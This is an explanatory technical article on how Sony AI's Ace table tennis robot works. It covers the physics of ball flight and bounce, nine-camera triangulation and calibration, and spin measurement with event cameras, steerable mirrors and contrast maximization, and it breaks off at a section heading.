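# How Sony AI's Ace table tennis robot sees the ball and moves its racket

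## What Ace is and what the ball demands of it

Ace is a robot that plays table tennis against people under the sport's official rules. Sony AI, a research division of the Sony group, began the project in 2020 and described the robot in *Nature* in April 2026. Peter Dürr, who directs Sony AI in Zürich, led the work. According to Sony AI (2026), Ace is the first robot to reach expert human level in a commonly played physical sport, and it has beaten elite players and, in later matches, professionals. Sony AI calls players "elite" if they have ten or more years of serious training and "professional" if they play in a professional league.

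Robots have played table tennis since their first competition in 1983, but most robots before Ace played beginners or amateurs, often under non-standard rules and with equipment that limited speed and spin, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). Google DeepMind's robot, described in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), won 13 of its 29 matches and lost every match against the most advanced players.

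### The parts, in the order a shot reaches them

Ace's vision system starts with nine frame cameras, which record whole images at fixed intervals, 200 times a second. A computer calculates the ball's position from its direction as seen by several of these cameras, a method called triangulation.

The ball's position alone does not give its spin, and 200 images a second are too few to read the spin from the ball's surface. A ball turning 160 times a second makes four fifths of a turn between images, which looks the same as a fifth of a turn backwards. Ace therefore also has three event cameras. Each pixel of an event camera reports only changes in brightness and when they happen, so there is no fixed gap between images. Steerable mirrors and a focusing lens keep the ball in each event camera's narrow view (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026, *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time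 Spin Estimation*).

The measurements go to the policy, a neural network that turns data about the ball and the robot into a movement command. Sony AI trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The command moves an arm with eight joints and a racket at the end. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes two of the joints as prismatic (they slide along a line) and six as revolute (they rotate).

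Ace's total latency, the delay between an event and the system's response to it, is 20.2 milliseconds according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). A ball at 20 m/s moves 40 cm in that time. An arm that followed the ball's latest measured position would always be late, so the racket has to go to where the ball will be. That position depends on the forces acting on the ball, which is very light.

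### Gravity, drag and the Magnus force

The ball is 40 mm across and weighs 2.7 g. The table is 2.74 m long and 1.525 m wide, with a net 15.25 cm high, according to Table Tennis England's *The Laws of Table Tennis* (2026). Sony AI says the ball can exceed 20 m/s and 160 revolutions per second in competitive play. At a steady 20 m/s, it would travel the length of the table in 0.14 seconds.

Engineers express spin as an angular velocity in radians per second (rad/s). One revolution is 2π radians, so 160 revolutions per second is about 1,000 rad/s. At that rate, a point on the ball's equator moves around the centre at 20 m/s, which may be as fast as the ball is travelling.

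Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, give the equation of flight that Sony AI uses:

$$m\mathbf{a} = m\mathbf{g} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_D\,\rho A\,|\mathbf{v}|\,\mathbf{v} \;-\; C_M\,\rho V\,\mathbf{v}\times\boldsymbol{\omega}$$

On the left are the ball's mass *m* and acceleration **a**. The first term on the right is gravity, a constant 0.026 newtons.

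The second term is drag, which points against the velocity **v** and grows with the square of the speed. *A* is the ball's cross-section (12.6 cm²), *ρ* the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³) and *C*<sub>D</sub> the measured drag coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.47, drag at 20 m/s is more than five times the ball's weight, so the ball slows down quickly and a small error in the coefficient matters.

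The third term is the Magnus force, the sideways push on a spinning ball as it moves through air. *V* is the ball's volume (33.5 cm³), *C*<sub>M</sub> is the Magnus coefficient and **ω** is the spin, a vector along the axis of rotation. The cross product makes the force perpendicular to both the direction of flight and the axis. Topspin, in which the top of the ball turns forwards, pushes the ball down, backspin pushes it up, and sidespin pushes it left or right. Spin about the line of flight, called corkspin, gives no Magnus force because the cross product of parallel vectors is zero. Simulations in *Towards Ball Spin and Trajectory Analysis in Table Tennis Broadcast Videos* (2025) started each shot identically and changed one component of spin at a time. Topspin, backspin and sidespin altered the path strongly, while corkspin altered it only slightly.

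Older models treated the two coefficients as constants. Conti and colleagues fitted them to almost 58,000 stretches of flight from 277 games and found that both change with speed and spin. For a ball without spin, *C*<sub>D</sub> falls from 0.55 at 2.5 m/s to 0.47 at 17.5 m/s. Spin can lower it further, to 0.37. The median error in the calculated path was 8.1 mm with the new coefficients and 15.8 mm with the standard model's constant ones.

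At 13.5 m/s, the Magnus coefficient is 0.383 − 0.00056*ω* for spins (*ω*) up to 550 rad/s and varies nonlinearly above that. Put into the equation, this gives a force of about 1.3 times the ball's weight at 340 rad/s, roughly the ball's weight near 550 rad/s, and 1.6 times its weight at 700 rad/s. Between 340 and 550 rad/s, a ball with more spin therefore curves less. Takeshi Miyazaki's group in Tokyo had already found a dip in the lift on spinning balls launched from a machine and named it the "spin-crisis", as UEC Tokyo's *Fluid mechanics of table tennis balls* (2017) reports. A robot therefore cannot assume that the ball's curve grows in proportion to its spin.

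According to Dürr, Sony AI's engineers for a while used a model that overestimated drag on very fast shots, so the ball came down later than predicted. They noticed the error only when stronger opponents drew harder smashes from the robot.

### One shot, with and without topspin

The figures below compare two balls that leave the racket 25 cm above one end of the table, at 13.5 m/s and rising at 5 degrees. One has no spin, and the other has 700 rad/s of topspin, about 111 revolutions per second. The figures come from Conti and colleagues' equation, with the coefficients fixed at their values for the launch speed.

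| | No spin | 700 rad/s of topspin |
|---|---|---|
| Drag coefficient | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Magnus force at launch | none | 1.6 times the ball's weight |
| Height of the ball above the table at the net | 31 cm | 23 cm |
| Distance at which it comes down to table height | 3.8 m | 2.3 m |
| Result | 1.1 m too long | lands 40 cm inside the end line |

Both balls clear the net, where their paths are only 8 cm apart. The paths end a metre and a half apart because the topspin ball is already dropping steeply at the net, while the other has barely begun to fall.

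Real matches show the same thing. In *The Functions of Spin on Shot Trajectory in Table Tennis*, Kusubori, Yoshida and Sekiya (2012) filmed the men's singles final of the 2010 Japan Open and analysed 30 successful drives, the standard attacking stroke with topspin. The drives flew 2.91 m on average. The paper calculated that without spin they would have flown 6.16 m on average, and all 30 would have missed the table. The calculation used a single average deceleration for each shot, so 6.16 m is a rough figure, but it is hard to dispute that the drives would have missed. Removing the spin made no significant difference to the length of 30 push shots, which are slower strokes with backspin or hardly any spin.

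### What spin does at the bounce

When the ball lands, friction acts on its lowest point. That point moves over the table at the ball's forward speed *v* minus the speed *rω* at which topspin carries the surface backwards, where *r* is the ball's radius. In the basic form of Conti and colleagues' model, the forward speed after the bounce is

$$v' = v - \alpha\,(v - r\omega), \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(\tfrac{2}{5},\; \frac{\mu\,(1+e)\,|v_z|}{|v - r\omega|}\right)$$

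Here *v*<sub>z</sub> is the vertical speed on landing, *μ* = 0.25 is the friction coefficient, and *e* is the share of vertical speed that the ball keeps, 0.98 minus 0.02 for every m/s of *v*<sub>z</sub>. If the ball grips the table and leaves it rolling, *α* is 2/5. If it slides throughout the contact, *α* is smaller. (Conti and colleagues add fitted corrections, which the figures below leave out.)

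The sign of *v* − *rω* determines whether the table slows the ball or speeds it up. The topspin ball in the example lands at 9.9 m/s forwards and 3.2 m/s downwards. Its surface speed, *rω*, is 14 m/s, so its lowest point is moving backwards and friction pushes the ball forwards. It leaves at 11.4 m/s, whereas a ball landing at the same speed without spin would leave at 8.4 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the two would be about 30 cm apart.

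Inaba, Tamaki and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Changing Table Tennis Ball Material*, measured friction and rebound for plastic balls and used the results to calculate the bounce for several typical strokes. In these calculations, a drive that landed with a forward speed of 42 km/h left the table at 43.4 km/h if it had 100 revolutions per second of topspin, and at 51.9 km/h if it had 170. A smash that landed at 77 km/h with 60 revolutions per second slowed to 61.2 km/h, as expected from the formula, because its surface speed was only about 27 km/h. The test balls all had backspin, so the topspin figures are calculated rather than measured from filmed bounces.

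Backspin adds to the speed of the contact point, so friction slows the ball more, and a ball with heavy backspin can bounce back towards the net. Corkspin hardly affects the ball's flight, but it moves the contact point sideways, so the ball bounces to one side.

### From a wrong measurement to a misplaced racket

If Ace measured the topspin in the example as 600 rad/s when it was really 700, the equation would put the ball 5 cm too high when the real ball touched the table. The predicted bounce would be 18 cm deeper and 18 milliseconds later than the real one, and the predicted ball would leave the table about 0.8 m/s too slowly. Some of these errors offset one another, but 40 milliseconds after the real bounce the ball would still be about 5 cm from its predicted position.

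That distance is large for a racket. Conti and colleagues expect their predictions of how the ball leaves the racket to be less reliable when the ball hits more than 5 cm from the centre, where it may strike the embossed logo or the edge. The racket's angle would also be wrong, because spin changes how the ball rebounds from the rubber as well as from the table.

An error in speed has a simpler effect, because it puts the predicted position off by an amount that grows with time. If the estimate for a ball leaving the table at 11.4 m/s is 5 per cent too low, the ball is about 6 cm ahead of its predicted position after a tenth of a second, and it reaches the planned contact point before the racket.

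In *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot*, Bi, Conti and colleagues (2026) measured how bad predictions affect the number of balls returned. They trained policies in simulators with a wrong drag coefficient (0.4 instead of 0.55), a wrong rebound coefficient (0.9 instead of 0.98) or both, then tested them on balls that followed the correct values. In every case, the policies returned more balls when their predictions used the correct physics, even though they had never trained with it.

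The team also replayed 200 recorded shots by professional players to a policy trained in simulation. With predictions about 120 milliseconds ahead from a physics model with fixed coefficients, the policy hit 136 of the balls and returned 81. With predictions from a neural network trained on real trajectories, it hit 170 and returned 117. Because the policy was the same in both runs, the 36 extra returns came entirely from better predictions of the ball's path. The two predictors differed in more than their coefficients, however, so this test does not isolate drag or bounce as the first one does.

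## Locating the ball with nine cameras

Ace measures the ball's position 200 times a second. For each measurement, its nine frame cameras take an image at the same moment, nine chips find the ball in the images, and a computer triangulates the point that best fits all the views. The result is three coordinates and a time.

### Finding the ball in an image

Each frame camera has a Sony IMX273 image sensor. According to its data sheet, the sensor has a resolution of 1456 × 1088 pixels, each 3.45 micrometres across. At full resolution, it can take up to 226.5 images a second with 10 bits of brightness per pixel (1,024 levels), but only 165.9 with 12 bits. Ace's frame cameras take 200 images a second, so they can't use 12 bits unless they read only part of the sensor.

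The IMX273 has a global shutter, so all its pixels collect light during the same interval. A rolling shutter exposes the rows of pixels one after another, which distorts a fast object because it moves between one row and the next. For triangulation, the timing is a bigger problem than the distortion. Suppose a rolling shutter took 4.4 milliseconds to get from the top row to the bottom, about as long as the IMX273 takes per image at its maximum 10-bit frame rate. A ball at 20 m/s would move almost 9 cm in that time. If the ball were near the top of one camera's image and near the bottom of another's, the two cameras would record it at positions almost 9 cm apart.

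The cameras also have to expose at the same time, because a ball travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 mm in a tenth of a millisecond. The IMX273 can start an exposure on an external electrical pulse. Sony AI's *Approximate Python Code*, a simplified version of Ace's software, uses the time of such a hardware trigger to calculate how old each position is when it arrives.

The nine cameras produce about 2.9 billion pixels a second, nearly all of them background. Each camera has its own field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which reduces each image to the position of the ball. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a single task. It can process pixels as they stream from the sensor, without waiting for a complete image. According to the *Supplementary Information* to the *Nature* article, the nine FPGAs together draw 64 watts, while the computer for the event cameras draws 381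 watts.

*Reliable Real Time Ball Tracking for Robot Table Tennis* (Gomez-Gonzalez, Nemmour and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple ball detector for an earlier robot. The team first tried a general-purpose neural network for finding objects, but it processed only about 60 small images a second, which gave 15 ball positions a second from four cameras. They replaced it with a single filter, 5 pixels by 5, that calculates how likely each pixel is to belong to the ball. The program starts with the most likely pixel and adds neighbours until the probability drops below a threshold. This method was about 50 times faster, and it worked because a table tennis ball is small, round and nearly all one colour.

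The detector can locate the ball's centre more precisely than one pixel. If an image covers a width of 5 m at the ball's distance, each pixel covers 3.4 mm, so the ball is about 12 pixels wide and covers roughly 100 pixels. Averaging the coordinates of those pixels gives the centre to a fraction of a pixel. The humanoid robot in *SMASH* (2026) picks out the ball's pixels by colour, then averages their coordinates.

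### From nine directions to one point

One camera's image gives the ball's direction but not its distance, so the ball could be anywhere on a line from the lens. A second camera adds a second line, and the ball should be where the two cross. Small errors in both lines make them pass a few millimetres apart, so the computer needs a rule for choosing the best point.

The usual rule starts from a model of the camera. A ball at the point **X** = (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) should appear in camera *i* at the pixel coordinates (*u*, *v*) given by

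$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix} = K_i\,[\,R_i \mid \mathbf{t}_i\,]\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\Z\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix *K*<sub>i</sub> holds the camera's focal length and image centre. *R*<sub>i</sub> and **t**<sub>i</sub> describe which way the camera points and where it is, and *s* is the ball's depth in front of it. Dividing by *s* gives the expected pixel position, written *π*<sub>i</sub>(**X**) below. If the detector found the ball at **x**<sub>i</sub>, triangulation means finding

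$$\hat{\mathbf{X}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{X}} \sum_{i=1}^{9} \left\lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \pi_i(\mathbf{X}) \right\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem. The distance inside the bars, called the reprojection error, is the gap in pixels between where the ball appeared and where a ball at **X** would have appeared. Each camera contributes two equations, one for *u* and one for *v*. Two cameras give four equations for the three unknown coordinates of **X**, and nine give eighteen.

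The division by *s* makes the problem nonlinear. *Role of Uncertainty in Anticipatory Trajectory Prediction for a Ping-Pong Playing Robot* (2023) describes a common shortcut, the direct linear transformation, which rearranges the equations into linear ones that a computer can solve in one step. That answer is often good enough. If it isn't, it can be the starting point for a few rounds of refinement.

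### Why nine cameras do better than two

Ace can locate the ball as long as any two of its nine cameras have a clear view of it. Google's robot in *Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) had only two cameras, as did the four-legged robot in *Whole Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis* (2025). A two-camera system loses the ball's position as soon as a shoulder, a racket or the robot's own arm blocks either view. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues had four cameras on the ceiling, but in many parts of their robot's workspace only two of them covered the ball.

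The angle between the views also matters. If two lines of sight meet at an angle *θ*, and each has a sideways error *σ* at the ball, the error along the direction midway between them is

$$\sigma_{\text{depth}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sin(\theta/2)}$$

At 90 degrees this equals *σ*. At 10 degrees it is eight times as large, because a small tilt in one of two nearly parallel lines moves their crossing point a long way. A stereo camera on a robot's head, as in *SMASH*, has its two lenses close together, so their lines of sight meet at a shallow angle unless the ball is very near. With nine cameras in different places, some pair will usually have lines of sight that meet at a wide angle.

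The third gain comes from averaging. If the cameras' errors are independent, the error in position falls with the square root of the number of cameras. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues simulated this with a random error of 1.3 pixels in each image and one detection in a hundred completely wrong. The position error was 7.1 mm with four cameras, 5.2 mm with eight, 3.5 mm with fifteen and 2.4 mm with thirty, very close to the square-root rule. By that rule, nine cameras give a little less than half the error of two. Doubling the number to eighteen would cut the error by only another 30 per cent, and every camera needs its own detector.

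### What calibration must supply

The least-squares formula takes *K*, *R* and **t** as given, so errors in them cause errors in the calculated ball position. Engineers measure *K* together with lens distortion, which bends straight lines in the image. *Robotic Table Tennis* notes that a fisheye lens covers more of the room, but that its distortion makes calibration harder and triangulation less certain.

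These properties of the lens and sensor don't change, so one calibration is enough. The camera's position and orientation need a new calibration after even a slight knock, because turning the camera by a tenth of a degree shifts its line of sight by 7 mm at a distance of 4 m.

Sony AI funded work on this problem at the University of Tübingen. In *eWand*, Gossard, Ziegler and colleagues (2023) calibrated four frame cameras and two event cameras, 3 to 5 m apart, with a stick carrying three glowing spheres. Someone waves the stick while all the cameras record it. A program jointly adjusts its estimates of the camera and sphere positions until the calculated images of the spheres match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The known distances between the spheres supply the scale, which the images alone cannot, because a room twice as large with a stick twice as long would look the same.

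The team checked the result against a commercial motion-capture system and found an average error of 9.3 mm. An alternative method that used a printed pattern of circles was off by 85 mm, even though its reprojection errors in the frame cameras were only about 0.2 pixels, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the stick. Each method used its own recordings. A good fit to the calibration images therefore doesn't guarantee accurate positions in the room, and engineers need to check those positions independently. Sony AI describes Ace as having "millimeter accuracy", so its error must be smaller than 9.3 mm.

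Calibration also has to put the cameras and the robot into the same coordinates. The motors' sensors give the racket's position relative to the robot's base, while the cameras give the ball's position relative to themselves. If the two coordinate systems are offset by 5 mm, the racket will be 5 mm off on every shot, however well the cameras are calibrated to one another. Many robots use the table as a common reference. The four-legged robot's calibration used the table's corners, marked by hand in an image from each camera. *SMASH*, whose cameras move with the robot, relies on seven printed tags on the table.

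### Velocity from successive positions

At 20 m/s the ball moves 10 cm between images, two and a half times its diameter. Ace's software estimates the ball's velocity from successive positions, so errors in position cause errors in velocity. The figures below assume that the ball moves at constant velocity and that position errors along one axis are independent between images, with a standard error of *σ* = 3 mm.

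With two positions, the velocity is the distance between them divided by Δ*t* = 5 ms. Both positions may be wrong, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t} = \frac{1.41 \times 3\ \text{mm}}{5\ \text{ms}} \approx 0.85\ \text{m/s}$$

A straight-line fit to *n* positions does much better:

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

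The error falls faster than it would from averaging alone because each extra image also lengthens the stretch of flight used to fit the slope.

| Positions in the fit | Time from first to last | Ball's travel at 20 m/s | Error in velocity | Effect on predicted position after 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 ms | 10 cm | 0.85 m/s | 8.5 cm |
| 5 | 20 ms | 40 cm | 0.19 m/s | 1.9 cm |
| 10 | 45 ms | 90 cm | 0.07 m/s | 0.7 cm |
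| 15 | 70 ms | 1.4 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.4 cm |

Two positions are too few, since an error of 8.5 cm is about the radius of a racket. Ace's policy receives fifteen past positions, each with its time. But fifteen images take 70 ms, half the time a ball at a steady 20 m/s needs to cross the table, so early in a fast shot the robot has to use a rougher estimate. If 3 mm were instead the average 3D distance from the true position, the error along each axis would be about 1.9 mm, and the values in the last two columns would be more than a third smaller.

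Drag and gravity change a real ball's velocity during the 70 ms. With a drag coefficient of 0.47, a ball slows from 20 m/s to 16.9 m/s over that time. The straight-line fit gives roughly the velocity in the middle of the interval, so its estimate for the latest image is nearly 1.5 m/s too high, about forty times the random error in the table. Gravity causes a smaller error in the same way, changing the vertical velocity by 0.34 m/s between the middle and end of the interval.

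One remedy is to fit a curve with an unknown constant acceleration. The random error in the latest velocity then rises to about 0.14 m/s, because the same fifteen positions must determine one more quantity. A better remedy is to calculate the acceleration from the equation of flight and fit only the starting position and velocity. Ace's position estimator contains a physics model with drag and gravity for predicting where the ball is now. With such a model, a 5 per cent error in the drag coefficient causes an error of about 0.07 m/s in the latest velocity. That is more than this fit's random error from fifteen positions, so improving the physics model would then help more than improving the cameras.

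Using more images does not reduce errors that all the positions share. A constant offset shifts every position equally, so it does not affect the velocity, but a scale error does. If calibration overestimates distances by half a per cent, a ball moving at 20 m/s appears to move at 20.1 m/s, whether the fit uses two images or fifteen.

### Blur, light and false detections

Even a global shutter leaves some blur. During a one-millisecond exposure, a ball at 20 m/s moves 20 mm, half its diameter, and its image becomes a streak. The middle of the streak still marks the ball's position halfway through the exposure, which is the same moment for all cameras that expose together, so the blur need not make the measured position much less accurate. It does make the ball fainter against the background. Cutting the exposure to a tenth of a millisecond reduces the blur to 2 mm but also removes nine tenths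 of the light.

Larger pixels would collect more light. Sony's IMX287, from the same family, is four times as sensitive as the IMX273 but has a quarter of the pixels, so a ball 12 pixels wide on the IMX273 would be only 6 pixels wide. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) reports that the matches take place on a court Sony built at its Tokyo headquarters, so Ace's engineers can make up for smaller pixels with brighter lamps.

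Uneven light causes a subtler error. If the detector misses a strip 4 mm deep on the shaded edge of the ball, the calculated centre moves about 1 mm towards the light. When all the cameras miss the same side, averaging their results does not remove the error.

False detections can shift the calculated position far more, because least squares gives large errors a lot of weight. Suppose one of the nine cameras detects something else as the ball, and the line of sight to that object passes 60 cm from the real ball. If the cameras were spread evenly in all directions, this would move the calculated position about 10 cm away from the ball.

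Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues guard against this by checking whether the cameras agree. Their program triangulates a candidate position from each pair of cameras, then counts how many of the other cameras detected the ball where that position would appear in their images. It keeps the largest group of cameras that agree and discards the rest. Nine cameras make only 36 pairs, and with eight cameras the whole procedure took about a hundredth of a millisecond on a laptop.

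In simulations with a quarter of all detections wrong, four cameras failed to produce any position 9.7 per cent of the time, and eight cameras 0.1 per cent. On the real robot, with four cameras, no error exceeded 10 cm, whereas an older system that triangulated from fixed pairs of cameras was occasionally wrong by tens of metres. Agreement between views cannot rule out a second ball rolling across the floor, because that ball is in the same place for every camera. The software has to detect that it is not moving like the ball in play.

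Whenever Ace has no measurement, for example because too few cameras have a clear view of the ball, the policy receives the value −1 in place of the measurement's time. This lets the neural network tell a gap from a real measurement and rely on earlier positions. Gaps still reduce Ace's performance, as does a slower camera. Sony AI's engineers replayed 623 recorded shots by human players to a simulated Ace, using policies trained for sensors running at full, half and a quarter of the normal rate. The slower the sensors, the smaller the share of balls Ace returned. For its 2026 matches against professionals, the company kept much of the perception system and worked on making ball detection faster, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

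## Measuring spin with event cameras and moving mirrors

The nine frame cameras are too slow to measure the ball's spin, and the ball is too small in their images. At 200 images a second, they can't distinguish a ball turning 160 times a second from one turning 40 times a second the other way. A camera must take more than two images per revolution to distinguish such spins, so the limit for these cameras is 100 revolutions per second, or 628 rad/s.

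A faster camera raises the limit. *SpinDOE* (2023) presents a method that measures up to 175 revolutions per second at 350 images a second, which is half the frame rate. But the method needs a pattern of dots on the ball, and a match ball has only its printed logo. If the ball is 12 pixels wide in the image, a logo a quarter as wide as the ball is 3 pixels wide. The logo is often on the far side of the ball, and at 160 revolutions per second it turns 58 degrees during a one-millisecond exposure.

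### What an event camera records

Ace therefore measures spin with three event cameras. Their sensor is the IMX636, which Sony AI says Sony developed with the camera company Prophesee. It has 1280 × 720 pixels, and each one works independently. A pixel stores the brightness at its last report and reports again once the brightness has changed by a fixed ratio:

$$\left|\ln L(t) - \ln L(t_0)\right| \ge C$$

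Here *L* is the light reaching the pixel, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time of the last report and *C* is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the pixel would report a 22 per cent rise or an 18 per cent fall in light. Each report, called an event, contains the pixel's coordinates, the time to about a microsecond, and whether the brightness rose (an ON event) or fell (an OFF event).

A pixel produces an OFF event when the front edge of a dark logo reaches it and an ON event when the logo has passed. At 160 revolutions per second, the logo can move at 20 m/s relative to the ball's centre. If each pixel covers 0.4 mm of the ball, the logo's edge crosses a pixel in 20 microseconds, which is long enough for the event times of neighbouring pixels to differ clearly. An event camera has no exposure time that would smear the logo, but it needs enough light because its pixels respond more slowly in the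 dark.

Event cameras also produce little data, because pixels pointed at a still background produce almost no events. In *1000 Rallies*, Kreiser, Aydin and colleagues (2026) used fixed IMX636 cameras to record matches between elite players and got an average of 0.8 million events a second. By comparison, one of Ace's frame cameras produces 317 million pixel values a second.

### Keeping the ball in view

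The camera needs a magnified view of the ball to read a small logo, and magnification narrows the field of view. Hu and colleagues use a telephoto lens with a field of view 1.8 degrees wide, which covers only 12.6 cm at a distance of 4 m. The camera uses just the central 320 × 320 pixels of its sensor. The ball appears about 100 pixels wide, roughly eight times as wide as in the example frame-camera image.

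The camera is too heavy to swing after a fast ball, so it stays still and views the ball through two small mirrors on fast motors. The pan mirror moves the line of sight left and right, and the tilt mirror moves it up and down. Turning a mirror by one degree turns the line of sight by two. A liquid lens, which changes its focal power electrically, keeps the ball in focus as its distance changes. The camera, mirrors and lens make up a gaze control system. Hu and colleagues built theirs from parts anyone can buy, apart from two 3D-printed mounts.

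In the tests by Hu and colleagues, positions from the frame cameras were 7.5 milliseconds old when they arrived. A ball crossing the view at 20 m/s moves 15 cm in that time, so mirrors aimed at its latest measured position would miss it completely. Even if the mirrors were centred on the ball, it would begin to leave the view about 2 milliseconds after they stopped moving.

Sony AI's published code deals with this by using the position estimator's prediction of where the ball is now. The program converts the predicted position into a pan angle, a tilt angle and a focal power for each of the three systems, and repeats this as fast as it can rather than once every 5 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues also use the event camera's own view to correct the mirrors when the ball drifts from the centre of the 320 × 320 pixels. If the system loses the ball, ball positions from the frame cameras help it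 find the ball again.

By following the ball, the mirrors also keep it almost still on the sensor, so most of the events inside its outline come from its rotation. A ball flying across a fixed event camera's view produces events all around its outline, which can far outnumber the few from the logo.

The software collects the events in a time surface, an image in which each pixel's value is the time of its latest event. A logo moving to the right leaves a trail with the newest times at its right end, so one time surface shows the logo's path and direction. A neural network finds the ball on the time surface and outputs the centre and radius of a circle around it, with a confidence score. The published code takes the median of the last five detections so that a single false detection can't move the circle. It then removes every event outside the circle.

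### Contrast maximization

Contrast maximization estimates the ball's spin by trying many spins and keeping the one that gives the sharpest image of the logo. For each spin, it rotates every event back by the angle the ball would have turned since a chosen moment. If the spin is right, events from the same part of the logo land in the same place instead of staying spread out, so the logo appears sharp.

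Hu and colleagues first place each event on a sphere with a radius of 1. For an event at pixel (*u*, *v*), on a ball with its centre at (*c*<sub>x</sub>, *c*<sub>y</sub>) and a radius of *r* pixels, the position on the sphere is

$$x = \frac{u-c_x}{r},\qquad y = \frac{v-c_y}{r},\qquad z = -\sqrt{1-x^2-y^2}$$

The minus sign selects the half of the ball that faces the camera. (The published code has a typing error in this formula, with *x*² in place of *y*². The version in the paper by Hu and colleagues is correct.)

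The program then rotates each event by a candidate spin **ω**:

$$\mathbf{x}'_k = R(-\boldsymbol{\omega}\,\Delta t_k)\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

Δ*t*<sub>k</sub> is the time of event *k* minus the reference time, and *R* is the rotation matrix for the angle and axis in brackets. Next, the program divides the sphere into cells by two angles, like latitude and longitude, and counts the rotated events in each cell:

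$$I[\mathbf{s}] = \sum_k \delta(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{s}'_k)$$

The function *δ* is 1 if event *k* ends up in cell **s** and 0 if it doesn't. The result *I* is an image of the ball's surface. Its score is the variance of the counts, and the estimated spin is the candidate with the highest score:

$$\boldsymbol{\omega}^* = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\omega}}\ \mathrm{Var}\big(I(\boldsymbol{\omega})\big)$$

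The total number of events is the same for every candidate, so the variance is high only if many events share a few cells.

For example, a ball 100 pixels wide turns at 600 rad/s about a vertical axis, and a tiny dot on its equator crosses the side facing the camera. The dot produces five events, 1 millisecond apart, at 47 and 28 pixels left of the centre, at the centre, and at 28 and 47 pixels right of it. Consecutive events are 34 degrees apart on the sphere, because the ball turns 0.6 radians per millisecond. The reference time is that of the middle event, and the cells are 36 strips around the equator, each 10 degrees wide.

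| Candidate spin | Gap between neighbouring events after rotation | Events in the occupied strips | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rad/s | 34° | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 |
| 300 rad/s | 17° | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 |
| 500 rad/s | 6° | 2, 1, 2 | 0.23 |
| 600 rad/s | 0° | 5 | 0.68 |
| 700 rad/s | 6° | 2, 1, 2 | 0.23 |

The correct spin has by far the highest score. But 0 and 300 rad/s have the same score, so a search that starts at 0 and looks for an improvement nearby would find none. Hu and colleagues first try a wide range of spin rates, then refine the best one with a method that doesn't need a slope. They also blur the image slightly, which makes the peak wider and easier to find.

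The example also shows why events avoid the frame cameras' ambiguity. With events exactly 1 millisecond apart, the next faster spin that would line them up equally well adds a full turn per millisecond, bringing it to almost 6,900 rad/s, which is faster than any table tennis ball spins. With images 5 milliseconds apart, the spins that fit equally well are only 1,257 rad/s apart, so a spin of 1,000 rad/s in one direction can be mistaken for 257 rad/s in the other.

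Earlier versions of contrast maximization counted events in a flat image. Hu and colleagues found that events from different parts of the ball could overlap in that image, and that events tended to gather at the ball's edge. Both effects can produce a high variance for the wrong spin. Counting events on a sphere instead puts each one back at its true place on the ball's surface.

### A neural network for speed

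The full search takes 37 milliseconds on average, about a quarter of the time a ball moving at a steady 20 m/s takes to cross the table. During a match, Ace therefore gets its first spin estimate from a neural network. The network takes a time surface covering the last 15 milliseconds and outputs the three components of the spin and an uncertainty for each.

Training such a network requires thousands of recordings with known spins. These are hard to get because a sensor attached to the ball would change its flight, and ordinary cameras produce the blur and ambiguity described above. Hu and colleagues instead ran the slow, accurate search on recorded shots and used its results as the training labels. Their 3,969 recordings of single shots came from a ball-throwing machine and from elite matches, with spins from 0 to 9,000 revolutions per minute (942 rad/s). The same procedure would work for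 another sport's ball without anyone labelling data by hand, but the network also learns any systematic errors in the search.

Nobody labelled the uncertainty either. The network learns it from the formula that training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=x,y,z}\Big(e^{-s_i}\,(\omega_i-\hat{\omega}_i)^2 + s_i\Big)$$

Here *ω*<sub>i</sub> is the label for one component, as a fraction of the largest spin in the data, *ω̂*<sub>i</sub> is the network's estimate, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the logarithm of the network's predicted variance. If the estimate is wrong by 0.1 and the network predicted a typical error of 0.1, that component adds −1.8 to the total. With a predicted error of 1, it adds about 0, and with 0.01, it adds 45. Predicting too small an error therefore raises the total far more than predicting too large an error. The network gets the lowest total by predicting large errors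 when the logo is hidden or the events are noisy, and small ones when the logo is clear.

The network usually gets the axis right but tends to underestimate fast spins, probably because few training shots had them. A fast form of contrast maximization corrects this by keeping the network's axis and varying only the rate of spin, which reduces the search from three dimensions to one. In the published code, a graphics processor tests 1,000 rates at once, from 30 to 170 per cent of the current estimate and never above 1,000 rad/s. For an estimate of 550 rad/s, the candidates run from 165 to 935 rad/s in steps of less than 1 rad/s, so the range would easily cover a true spin of 700 rad/s.

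The code uses the new rate only if the image has enough contrast, and otherwise keeps the network's estimate. It doesn't search below 50 rad/s, because even at 50 rad/s the ball turns only 43 degrees in 15 milliseconds, so the logo's trail is short. Hu and colleagues report that the whole system produces 750 estimates a second with a latency of 3 milliseconds.

### Three views of one logo

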